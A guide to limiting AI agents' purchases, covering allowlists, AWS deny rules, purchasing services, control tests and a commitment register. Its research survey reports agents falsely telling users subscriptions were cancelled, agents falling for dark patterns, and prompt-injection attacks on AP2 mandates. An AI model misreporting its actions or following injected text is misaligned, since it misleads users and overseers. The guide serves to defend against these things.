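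Azure Marketplace, for example, sells other companies' software to customers of Microsoft's cloud. A customer's administrators can switch on a private version in which employees can deploy only approved offers. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about governance and control* explains that administrators can approve individual plans or choose "Current and future plan". The second option is risky for an owner who wants to avoid long contracts, because if the seller later adds a three-year plan, an agent could buy it before anyone has read the terms.

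Private offers need similar care because they may last longer than the public plan: a seller writes each one for a single customer, sometimes with special prices and conditions. According to Microsoft, a company can set its private marketplace to enable these offers automatically, but an owner who limits contract length should leave that setting off.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a similar feature, but companies use it to approve products instead of plans. If a product offers a monthly and a three-year contract, approving it allows both. The approval doesn't limit the number of purchases either, since AWS (2026) now lets one account hold several agreements for the same product. AWS's *Private Marketplace* also lists purchases that the feature does not control. For instance, an agent can launch more copies of software the company already subscribes to, and can use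 AI models that Amazon's Bedrock service enables automatically.

Some merchants offer several billing periods within one plan, so each allowlist entry should include the billing period, the price and the renewal setting.

### Lists built into the purchasing route

With this kind of allowlist, the agent doesn't pay at all. It asks a service run by the owner for an item from a catalogue, and the service buys a version that a person has already approved. A request for a newsletter plan might work like this:

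1. The agent asks for "newsletter, monthly" and gives a reason.
2. The service looks up the merchant, plan identifier, price, billing period and renewal setting, and the date when someone last read the terms.
3. It compares the entry with the merchant's current price and terms. If either has changed, it stops and asks a person.
4. It buys offer A with a card that the agent never sees.
5. It gives the agent access to the newsletter tools, but not to the billing pages.

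An agent that mistakes C for A can't commit the company to C, because it never chooses an option at the checkout. The method also works at merchants that support none of the agent payment protocols. But someone has to build the purchase procedure for each item and repair it when the merchant changes its checkout. The service should be ordinary software, since a second language model reading the same page could make the same mistake.

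The last step is necessary because the merchant may keep the card details. With a full login, the agent could switch from A to B in the account settings, and the merchant would charge the stored card.

Companies can already build such a service for AWS's software marketplace. AWS (2026) announced in May that customers' software can get estimates, accept offers and track charges there. AWS also describes a buyer portal, separate from its own shop pages, that handles product searches and subscriptions.

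AWS has separate permissions for creating a purchase request and accepting it, but its permission reference also links creating a request to a broader permission, `Subscribe`, which covers subscribing to products and turning on their automatic renewal. If the agent creates requests and the service accepts them, the agent might therefore be able to buy without the service. It is safer to give all three permissions to the service and none to the agent.

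### Purchases that trigger no card decision

A cloud account already has a payment method attached, so an agent that manages servers there may be able to commit the company with a single command. The provider adds the cost to a later bill, so it doesn't ask the issuer to approve anything when the agent makes the commitment.

AWS's savings plans work this way. The customer promises to spend a certain amount per hour for a fixed term in return for lower prices. According to AWS's *create-savings-plan*, the commitment can be anything from a tenth of a cent to $1 million an hour, and the customer doesn't have to pay in advance.

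Suppose the agent runs servers that cost $100 a month and buys a one-year plan at $0.10 an hour with nothing upfront. A year has 8,760 hours, so the plan commits the company to $876, or about $73 a month. If the plan covers all of the servers' use, the monthly bill falls by about $27, and anyone monitoring the card sees lower charges. But if the agent finishes its work after two months and the company deletes the servers, the company still owes about $730 over the next ten months.

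The issuer eventually receives a request for the whole monthly bill. If the issuer declines it, the company still owes the money, and the provider may suspend services the company needs.

According to the security company Trend Micro, reserved instances give a discount on server capacity for a term of one or three years, and customers can choose to pay nothing upfront. AWS's *PurchaseReservedInstancesOffering* shows that the purchase command identifies the offer by a code, so software has to look up the code to find the term. An agent can also buy reserved time on AI processors with the command in AWS's *PurchaseCapacityBlock*.

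Stopping the agent may not stop a purchase it has already scheduled. The savings plan command can set a later purchase time, and AWS can hold such plans in a queue. An owner who shuts down an agent should check the queue and delete any unwanted plans.

### Denying reservations at a cloud provider

These purchases call for an account-side restriction, a limit set in the buyer's account with the supplier. At AWS, the owner can write permission rules that allow or deny particular commands. The following rule, attached to the agent's identity, denies the main long-term purchases:

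```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "savingsplans:CreateSavingsPlan",
      "ec2:PurchaseReservedInstancesOffering",
      "ec2:PurchaseCapacityBlock",
      "rds:PurchaseReservedDBInstancesOffering",
      "dynamodb:PurchaseReservedCapacityOfferings",
      "aws-marketplace:Subscribe",
      "aws-marketplace:CreateAgreementRequest",
      "aws-marketplace:AcceptAgreementRequest",
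      "route53domains:RegisterDomain",
      "route53domains:RenewDomain",
      "route53domains:TransferDomain",
      "route53domains:EnableDomainAutoRenew"
    ],
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

At AWS, a denial overrides any other rule that would allow the same command. The agent can still run pay-as-you-go servers if it has permission to do so. The owner can also give it AWS's read-only access to savings plans, so that it can recommend a plan to a person.

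The rule also covers purchases that an agent makes by clicking through web pages. AWS sells reserved capacity for its database service DynamoDB only through its website, but the owner can still deny those purchases with the same kind of rule.

An owner might prefer to allow one-year plans and deny three-year ones, but AWS's rules can't do this. AWS's *Can I do that with policy?* explains that a rule can test only the details AWS supplies when it checks a command. For instance, a rule can't limit the memory of a new cloud function, because AWS doesn't supply the memory size. For a savings plan, according to AWS, the only details specific to the purchase that a rule can test are labels. The owner could require the label "one year", but the agent writes the label itself and could put it on a three-year plan.

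For gaps like this, AWS suggests software that detects a forbidden change and reverses it. This works better for a firewall setting than for a three-year contract. AWS has a command for returning a savings plan, but an owner should check the conditions before relying on it.

The short rule above doesn't cover every AWS service. *Deny Making Agreement Purchases and Reservations*, an unofficial example, denies more than 50 commands to everyone except named roles, such as a cloud engineering team. Some of these commands lock stored data against deletion, which can also create a long commitment because the company may have to pay for storage until the lock expires. The example omits the command that turns on automatic renewal for a domain, so an owner who uses the example should add that command and check for newer services that it doesn't cover.

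A company with several AWS accounts can apply such a denial to all of them with a service control policy, a rule for the whole organisation. AWS's *Service control policy examples* describes these policies as coarse guardrails that don't grant access. They don't restrict the organisation's management account, so the agent should not work in it. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own permissions or take on an exempt role.

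Microsoft's cloud has a simpler switch for software purchases. According to Microsoft's *Purchase control options in Azure Marketplace*, customers on one type of agreement can allow all marketplace purchases, only free ones, or none. As of 2024, according to Microsoft, anyone with owner or contributor rights on an Azure subscription could buy in the marketplace, and an agent might receive those rights just to manage servers. The purchase control page also describes AppSource, another Microsoft store, where buyers can pay by card instead of through Azure. The Azure controls don't cover those card payments, so the owner needs a card rule as well.

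### Registration length and renewal at a registrar

Amazon's domain registration service, Route 53, also adds purchases to the customer's AWS bill. Under AWS's *RegisterDomain*, the buyer chooses a period of one to ten years, and automatic renewal is on unless the buyer turns it off. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Route 53 Domains* lists no condition that a rule could use to limit the number of years. An agent with permission to register a name for one year can therefore register it for ten.

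A purchasing service solves this. The owner blocks the agent from registering or renewing directly, and the service sends every request with a one-year term and automatic renewal off.

Manual renewals need the same treatment because they can also extend a registration by as many as ten years. The sample request in AWS's *RenewDomain* renews a name for six years, and a careless agent could copy that term. The request can include a maximum price, and the renewal fails if it would cost more. If a name costs $12 a year, a maximum of $15 should allow a one-year renewal and block a two-year one. But whoever sends the request sets the maximum, so it protects the owner only if the service sends the request.

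If automatic renewal is off and nobody renews the domain name, the company's website and email may stop working. AWS advises renewing several weeks before the expiry date because some registries delete names early. A person may reasonably turn automatic renewal back on for a name in regular use. This typically adds one year, but some domain endings have longer renewal periods, according to AWS's *Extending the registration period for a domain*.

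### A policy for five suppliers

The next table combines these measures for a company whose agent uses a web host, a registrar, a cloud provider and a software marketplace, and sometimes finds a seller the company doesn't know. The prices are invented. The host charges $10 a month, $96 a year, or $8 a month on a one-year contract.

| Supplier | Permitted plan | Charge limit | Account setting | What a person must approve |
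|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web host | The $10 monthly plan, with no minimum term | Exactly $10, once a month | The agent's login can't change the plan or billing details | Any other plan or price |
| Domain registrar | A one-year registration at $12 | $15 per name, for up to three names a month | Automatic renewal off, and only the purchasing service can register or renew | A longer period, a renewal or a fourth name |
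| Cloud provider | Pay-as-you-go servers | $150 a month, with an alert at $100 | A rule that denies reservations and savings plans | Any reservation or savings plan, or use above $100 |
| Software marketplace | Approved pay-as-you-go products, with one agreement for each | An estimated $50 a month per product | A private marketplace, and no permission for the agent to subscribe | A new product, a private offer, a fixed term or a second agreement |
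| Unknown seller | None | $0 until approval, then the exact price on a single-use card | Renewal off from the first day, where possible | Every purchase |

At the host, a live rule checks for the exact price, which keeps out the one-year contract at $8 a month.

The $150 card limit is the weakest control in the table, because the provider sends the bill after the agent has used the servers. The alert at $100 is more useful because someone can still switch off servers before the month ends. If the registrar bills a cloud account, as Route 53 does, the purchasing service has to apply the $15 limit, because the card issuer won't see a separate charge for the domain name.

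The marketplace entry permits only pay-as-you-go products because AWS lets buyers cancel those agreements themselves. For any other type, buyers have to ask the seller to start the cancellation. The $50 limit relies on the purchasing service's estimate, so the service also has to monitor actual use.

When the seller is unknown, a person reads the terms and applies the full rule on commitment length, exit cost and what happens if nobody acts.

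An approval request should show the merchant's order page, not just the agent's summary, along with the commitment's end date, exit cost and next renewal date. The approval should cover one order at one price and expire if the agent doesn't use it. If nobody answers, the purchase should fail.

AWS (2025) announced in December that administrators can also require buyers on its marketplace to enter a purchase order number. This works as an approval step if only people can issue the numbers and someone checks them. Otherwise, an agent could invent one.

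### What the restrictions cost

Any strict allowlist will refuse some purchases that the owner would have accepted. If the refusal gives no reason, an agent may keep retrying or turn to a worse seller. AWS warns that human developers similarly lose time troubleshooting when nobody has told them about a restriction.

A refusal should therefore explain what to do next. When a product is not approved in a private marketplace, AWS displays a red banner and, if the administrator allows requests, a request button (AWS, *Private marketplaces for users*, 2025). Administrators can give a reason when they decline a request and can block further requests for the same product (AWS, *Managing user requests for products in a private marketplace*). Blocking is useful when an agent keeps asking. AWS advises companies to approve the products they already use before they create the private marketplace, to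 avoid disruption at the start.

The list also needs upkeep. If the host raises its price from $10 to $11, the exact-price rule declines the next payment, and the website may go offline until someone updates the entry. A change in terms is harder to notice, because the host might keep the plan's name and price but add a one-year minimum term for new customers, and the next purchase would still match the list. Each entry should therefore expire after, say, 90 days unless someone rereads the terms. AWS lets customers' software add and remove approved products, so the owner can automate the removal.

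Human approval can take more time than a small purchase justifies. At $60 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $10, almost as much as a $12 domain. Forty reviews a month take nearly seven hours, and someone who sees forty similar requests may stop reading them properly. Waiting for approval can also mean missing the purchase, because a domain name that is available on Friday evening may be gone by Monday. It makes more sense to give standing approval to cheap routine purchases, with a monthly cap, and save reviews for long commitments and unusual purchases.

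Allowlists also favour established sellers. If a new host offers the same monthly plan for $8, the agent keeps buying the approved one for $10, and the company pays $24 more a year. The owner can reduce this advantage by reviewing new sellers' contract terms instead of their size. Large companies are not a safe default, since Adobe and Apple both sell one-year commitments paid monthly.

### Resellers, marketplaces and stored value

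A merchant list identifies the company that collects the money, but a different company may provide the service and set the terms. A reseller can offer many suppliers' products, each with its own minimum term. A marketplace may collect payments for thousands of sellers under one name, so approving the marketplace approves them all. Even the storefront may belong to another company. For example, AWS lets partner companies build their own storefronts on its marketplace.

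Stored value, such as a gift card or a prepaid balance, separates the payment from the purchase. The issuer approves the top-up but has no part in what the agent later buys with the balance. If the agent builds up a balance through small top-ups and the seller accepts it for offer B, the limit per charge never applies to that purchase.

For these sellers, the owner should approve individual products or use a purchasing service. Gift cards should stay off the allowlist. A limit on each non-refundable balance, such as the $50 used earlier, keeps the possible loss small. If the seller has no setting to restrict what the agent buys with the balance, a person should approve every top-up.

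## Testing the controls before an agent uses them

Testing a payment limit that looks correct in the settings can find faults before they cost anything. For example, the owner may have entered 20 instead of 2,000 when the processor takes amounts in cents, or the card may approve every payment when the software running the live rule crashes.

For most of these tests, a short script that attempts specific purchases works better than the agent. If the agent happens to choose the $20 monthly plan, the tester doesn't learn whether the card would have refused the annual one.

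### Confirming each limit

Many processors have a test environment where payments behave much like real ones but no money moves. For Shared Payment Tokens, the tester acts as the seller. Stripe's *Testing* describes how to create a test token, charge it and wait for an event called `shared_payment.granted_token.used`. The sample token has a $100 limit and the sample charge is $100, so the example tests only a valid payment. The tester has to add payments that should fail, such as a charge one cent over the limit and another made after the token expires.

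The evidence from a test is in the token's record, which, according to Stripe's *Create a test SharedPaymentGrantedToken*, shows the amount captured and when and why the token was deactivated. After a refused payment on a new token, the captured amount should still be zero. A token that passes every test can still pay the first $16 of offer C, the one-year contract billed monthly.

The company can test its virtual card with a $20 charge from the mailing service, a $20 charge from another merchant and a $19.20 charge from the mailing service. Under the exact-price rule, only the first should pass. The company can then switch off the software that applies the rule and repeat the first charge, which the card should now decline.

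### Running the six offers

To test the controls against offers A to F, the company can build a small test shop that sells all of them and sends its charges to the processor's test environment. The script tries to buy each offer with every control switched on, and only A, the monthly plan, should go through. The tester should check the shop for orders as well as payments. If the script starts the trial in E, the controls have failed, even if the card later declines the $192 charge.

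The shop should also sell a version of C at $20 a month, which the exact-price rule can't tell from A. Switching off one control at a time is also useful. If this version passes with only the plan allowlist off, the company has only one defence against such contracts.

The shop can run on a simulated clock, so a renewal takes minutes instead of a month. The controls should refuse E at signup, so the tester has to start its trial by hand to see what the card does on day 14.

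The company needs a real merchant to test card replacement, because a test environment normally doesn't include the network services that pass on new card details. It can buy a cheap monthly plan, replace the card, and check both the old and new card numbers for a charge on the next billing date.

The final test also uses real purchases. The agent buys A and rents a small server, and the tester then removes the agent's access. A person cancels A and deletes the server the same day. After 31 days, the company should owe nothing more. In a second run, nobody cancels anything, so the company can see which charges continue. A should renew for $20, and the server should trigger the spending alert.

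| Test | Expected result | Log entry that proves it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a $20 token $20, and a new one $20.01 | Only the $20 charge succeeds | Captured amounts of 2000 and 0 | Any captured amount on the second token |
| Charge a token after its expiry time | The charge fails | A deactivation time and reason, with nothing captured | A "used" event after the expiry time |
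| Charge the card with the live rule off | The card declines | A decline that gives the timeout as its reason | An approval |
| Attempt offers A to F | Only A goes through | A refusal for each other offer, naming the fact that failed | An order for B to F at the shop, paid or not |
| Let E's trial convert | The $192 charge fails | A declined request on day 14 | An approval, or no record of the attempt |
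| Renew A at $20, then at $23 | Only the $20 renewal succeeds | One approval and one decline, both matched to plan A | An approval at $23 |
| Replace the card during a subscription | The merchant can't charge the new card until the owner provides its number | A decline on the old number and no request on the new one | A charge on the new card |
| Stop the agent and cancel everything | Nothing more falls due after 31 days | Written confirmation from each supplier of a zero balance | A later charge, invoice or unpaid instalment |

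The tester should recheck the last result a few days later, since charges can take a day or two to appear. A card statement alone is not enough, because it doesn't show debts a merchant has failed to collect.

Each log entry should include the page or signed order on which the purchase was based, because a record that contains only "approved, $20" doesn't show what the agent was shown or what it accepted. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which describes a benchmark of how ready merchants' websites are for agents, points out that a dispute can depend on these details.

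### Two error rates

Controls can fail by allowing a purchase they should stop or by stopping one they should allow. Two measures keep these errors apart:

**miss rate = over-long commitments the controls let through ÷ over-long commitments attempted**

**false refusal rate = permitted purchases the controls refused ÷ permitted purchases attempted**

Suppose a script makes 100 invented purchase attempts, 30 over-long and 70 permitted, where "over-long" includes credit above the $50 limit. The company compares the full set of controls, including the plan allowlist and the exact-price rule, with a card that has only a $25 limit per charge.

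| Attempts | Number | Errors with the $25 limit alone | Errors with the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, D and F | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| C: one-year minimum, paid monthly | 8 | 8 let through | 0 |
| E: trial, then a year | 4 | 4 let through | 0 |
| Approved $20 plan that now has a one-year minimum | 1 | 1 let through | 1 let through |
| A at exactly $20 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| A with tax added | 6 | 0 | 6 refused |
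| One-year domain at $12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| $30 monthly plans from sellers not on the list | 8 | 8 refused | 8 refused |

With the $25 limit alone, the miss rate is 43% (13 of 30) and the false refusal rate is 11% (8 of 70). The full set of controls lowers the miss rate to 3% (1 of 30) but raises the false refusal rate to 20% (14 of 70). Total errors fall from 21 to 15, so reporting only the total would hide the increase in false refusals.

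Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what each error costs. Suppose each refusal leads to a $10 review, it costs $88 to leave C, and the plan with new terms has $220 left to pay and no early exit. The $25 limit would then cost $1,004, plus anything the merchant claims for the four trials, while the full set would cost $360. Allowing for tax in the price rule would prevent six refusals and save another $60.

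The owner should decide which attempts are permitted before seeing any results. A general idea of "reasonable" purchases is a poor basis for the test because people disagree about what is reasonable. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), fifteen people judged how far an agent could go without asking in 270 shopping cases, and they often set different limits. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median accuracy of 79%.

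If the controls block all 30 test attempts to buy a commitment longer than the limit, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. For *n* independent attempts with no failures, the upper bound is about 3 ÷ *n*, so it takes about 300 attempts to support a claim of less than 1%. These attempts need different merchants, prices and contract wordings, because ordinary software gives the same result each time an order is repeated.

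### How agents behave at checkout

The script tests whether the limits work, but not how often the agent will run into them. Several research groups have tested agents on shopping pages, many of which contain dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. None of the experiments reports the length of the contracts agents accepted, but some tested closely related behaviour.

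In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) included a pop-up for a free trial that would later charge the stored card. The accept button was prominent, and the decline button was behind "more options". Across all 14 of their designs, agents fell for a dark pattern 41% of the time when it was the only one present. The agents' rates ranged from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. In a sample of failed tasks, the weaker agents had mostly avoided the dark pattern by getting stuck or giving up before they reached it.

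Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found that agents fell for deceptive designs on generated websites between 60% and 79% of the time, compared with 31% for people. For "sneaking", which covers preselected extras and hidden costs, the rate was 55% for people and between 50% and 86% for agents. A person who approves an order on the merchant's own page may therefore also miss a preselected annual plan, which is a good reason to show the end date and exit cost separately.

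More recent experiments found smaller effects from preselected options. In Liu's *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), agents bought a preselected extra in 11% of the bookings where the user didn't want it. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways in which marketplaces steer buyers. Used one at a time on GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, defaults and bundles reduced the share of purchases that were the best option by at most 10 percentage points, while sponsored placement reduced it by 37. With all eight active, the share across five model families fell from 78.6% to 17.3%.

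Information shown late was a particular problem. When a shop showed the full price only on the product page, GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 attempts. A minimum term shown only near the end of a checkout could mislead an agent in a similar way, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

The studies conflict on whether better models are safer. Cuvin et al. found that larger models fell for more dark patterns, while Li et al. and Liu found that more capable models usually served the user better. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring. An agent that stalls before it reaches a trap looks safe in *DECEPTICON*, but it counts as a failure in *CAVEAT* because it hasn't bought the best product.

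In the experiment closest to a choice of subscription, *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) let agents choose among price tiers. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the top tier or a more expensive package in 20 of 27 subscriptions, while GPT-4o chose the cheapest in 13 of 23. When asked about an existing newspaper subscription, the models advised keeping it in 27 of 30 runs. An agent that reviews its own renewals may therefore be too willing to approve them.

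Agents can also be wrong about whether they have cancelled a subscription. Liu tested cancellation pages that offered discounts or a pause. On these pages, 440 attempts ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of them the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled. All of these false reports came from seven of the 17 models.

| Study | Models | Trials | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
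| Ersoy and colleagues | GPT-4o in six agents, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in three of them | 88 scenarios with one dark pattern, three runs per agent | Four simulated websites and older models |
| Cuvin and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 700 tasks, ten attempts per agent and task | AI-generated pages in 600 tasks, and older models |
| Liu | 17 open-weight models | 1,510 booking scenarios, one run per model | Text pages with six options, and no closed models |
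| Li and colleagues | Five model families in the main test | 52 tasks with and without steering, three runs each | Simulated shops, with all eight methods active in the main test |
| Shimizu and colleagues | 16 models from four vendors | 270 cases with human judgements | People played the buyers, and only for fashion and hotels |
| *Machine-Readable Ads* | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 subscriptions by GPT-4o and 27 by Gemini | Price tiers only, and older models |

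### Security tests of agent payments

Besides the dark patterns found in ordinary selling, an agent may face deliberate attacks. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines version 0.2 of AP2, the protocol for signed purchases. It lists 48 threats and rates eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. The researchers found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated five attacks that together covered all eight. The ratings describe severity, not how often attacks would succeed against a real wallet.

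Their main conclusion is that valid signatures don't guarantee that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. An attacker who influences what the agent reads before it prepares an order doesn't need to forge anything. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a test of AP2 purchases with the user present, likewise argues that mandates don't protect the agent's reasoning.

According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), AP2's security document treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible and relies on the constraints in open mandates to limit the damage. AP2's sample agent for absent users restricts payees to a list and amounts to a range. The sample for present users leaves the constraints empty, so a developer who starts from it may get valid signatures without these limits.

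An owner can test for this by reading a mandate the agent has prepared and then submitting orders that break each of its constraints. The company can also put harmless misleading text in its own test shop. The agent may follow the text and try to buy B, but the controls should still refuse the order.

### Instructions or outside limits

These experiments are a strong reason not to rely on instructions alone. Ersoy and colleagues told agents exactly how to avoid particular dark patterns, and the agents still fell for them 43% of the time, though this test covered only two scenarios. In *DECEPTICON*, definitions and examples of dark patterns reduced the rate at which GPT-4o fell for them from 79% to 60%. Liu gave two models a checklist of the benchmark's own criteria, which raised their success by at most 9 points.

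Some instructions do work well. In Liu's cancellation test, agents accepted a discount or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, they accepted none. So an owner should still give the agent the 31-day limit and tell it to decline retention offers. Good instructions also reduce how often the agent attempts a purchase that the controls must refuse.

Software around the agent can improve its choices too. GPT-5.6 Terra bought the best product in 12% of attempts in *CAVEAT*'s general shop. A detailed prompt raised this to 30%. Li and colleagues then raised it to 67% by having the model write down the user's requirements before shopping and giving it a tool to check its decision. The model still had to use the tool correctly, so this software can't replace a limit on payment.

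A limit outside the agent still applies when instructions fail, but it can miss some purchases. Suppose the agent tries to make an over-long commitment in 100 of every 1,000 purchases, and the controls miss 3% of over-long commitments. If the agent's errors and the controls' errors are unrelated, three get through. More could get through if the errors are related, as they can be when a merchant hides a minimum term, which may mislead both the agent and the person who put the plan on the allowlist.

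The company should repeat the scripted tests whenever it changes a card provider, a rule or an allowlist entry. It should also watch the agent itself shop in the test environment after switching it to another model, even one from the same family. At low reasoning effort and with all steering methods active, three GPT-5.6 models made the best purchase in 0%, 12% and 52% of attempts.

### A monthly review of live commitments

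Tests before launch can't catch a contract whose terms change later or a forgotten server. The company therefore needs a register of everything the agent has bought that can still cost money, with a person responsible for each entry. The invented example below shows the register on 1 March 2027, after that day's payments.

| Commitment | Responsible person | Ends if someone cancels today | Cost of leaving today | If nobody acts |
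|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, plan A | Marketing manager | 31 March 2027 | $0 | Renews for $20 on 1 April |
| Domain name, one year | Office manager | 10 January 2028 | $0, with no refund | Expires on 10 January 2028 |
| Survey tool, one-year minimum at $16 a month | Marketing manager | Today, or 30 November 2027 without the exit fee | $64 | Costs $128 more, then renews on 1 December |
| Cloud server | Nobody | When someone deletes it | Charges since the last bill | Keeps running |

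The reviewer compares the register with card statements, supplier accounts and the mailbox the agent used. A charge without an entry means someone bypassed the controls or forgot to record a purchase. An entry whose expected charge is missing may be an unpaid debt.

The company should deal first with the cloud server, which has no responsible person and no end date. Someone should take charge of it or delete it that day. The controls should have blocked the survey tool commitment. If nobody needs the tool, paying the $64 exit fee is better than paying $128 for the remaining eight months. The company should then add the same type of contract to its test shop.

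The register should contain the merchant's confirmation of every cancellation rather than the agent's report. The reviewer should also read a sample of the month's refusals and approvals. Refused purchases that the owner would have allowed show which rules are too strict. Reading a few approved contracts in full may reveal a minimum term that every automatic check missed.
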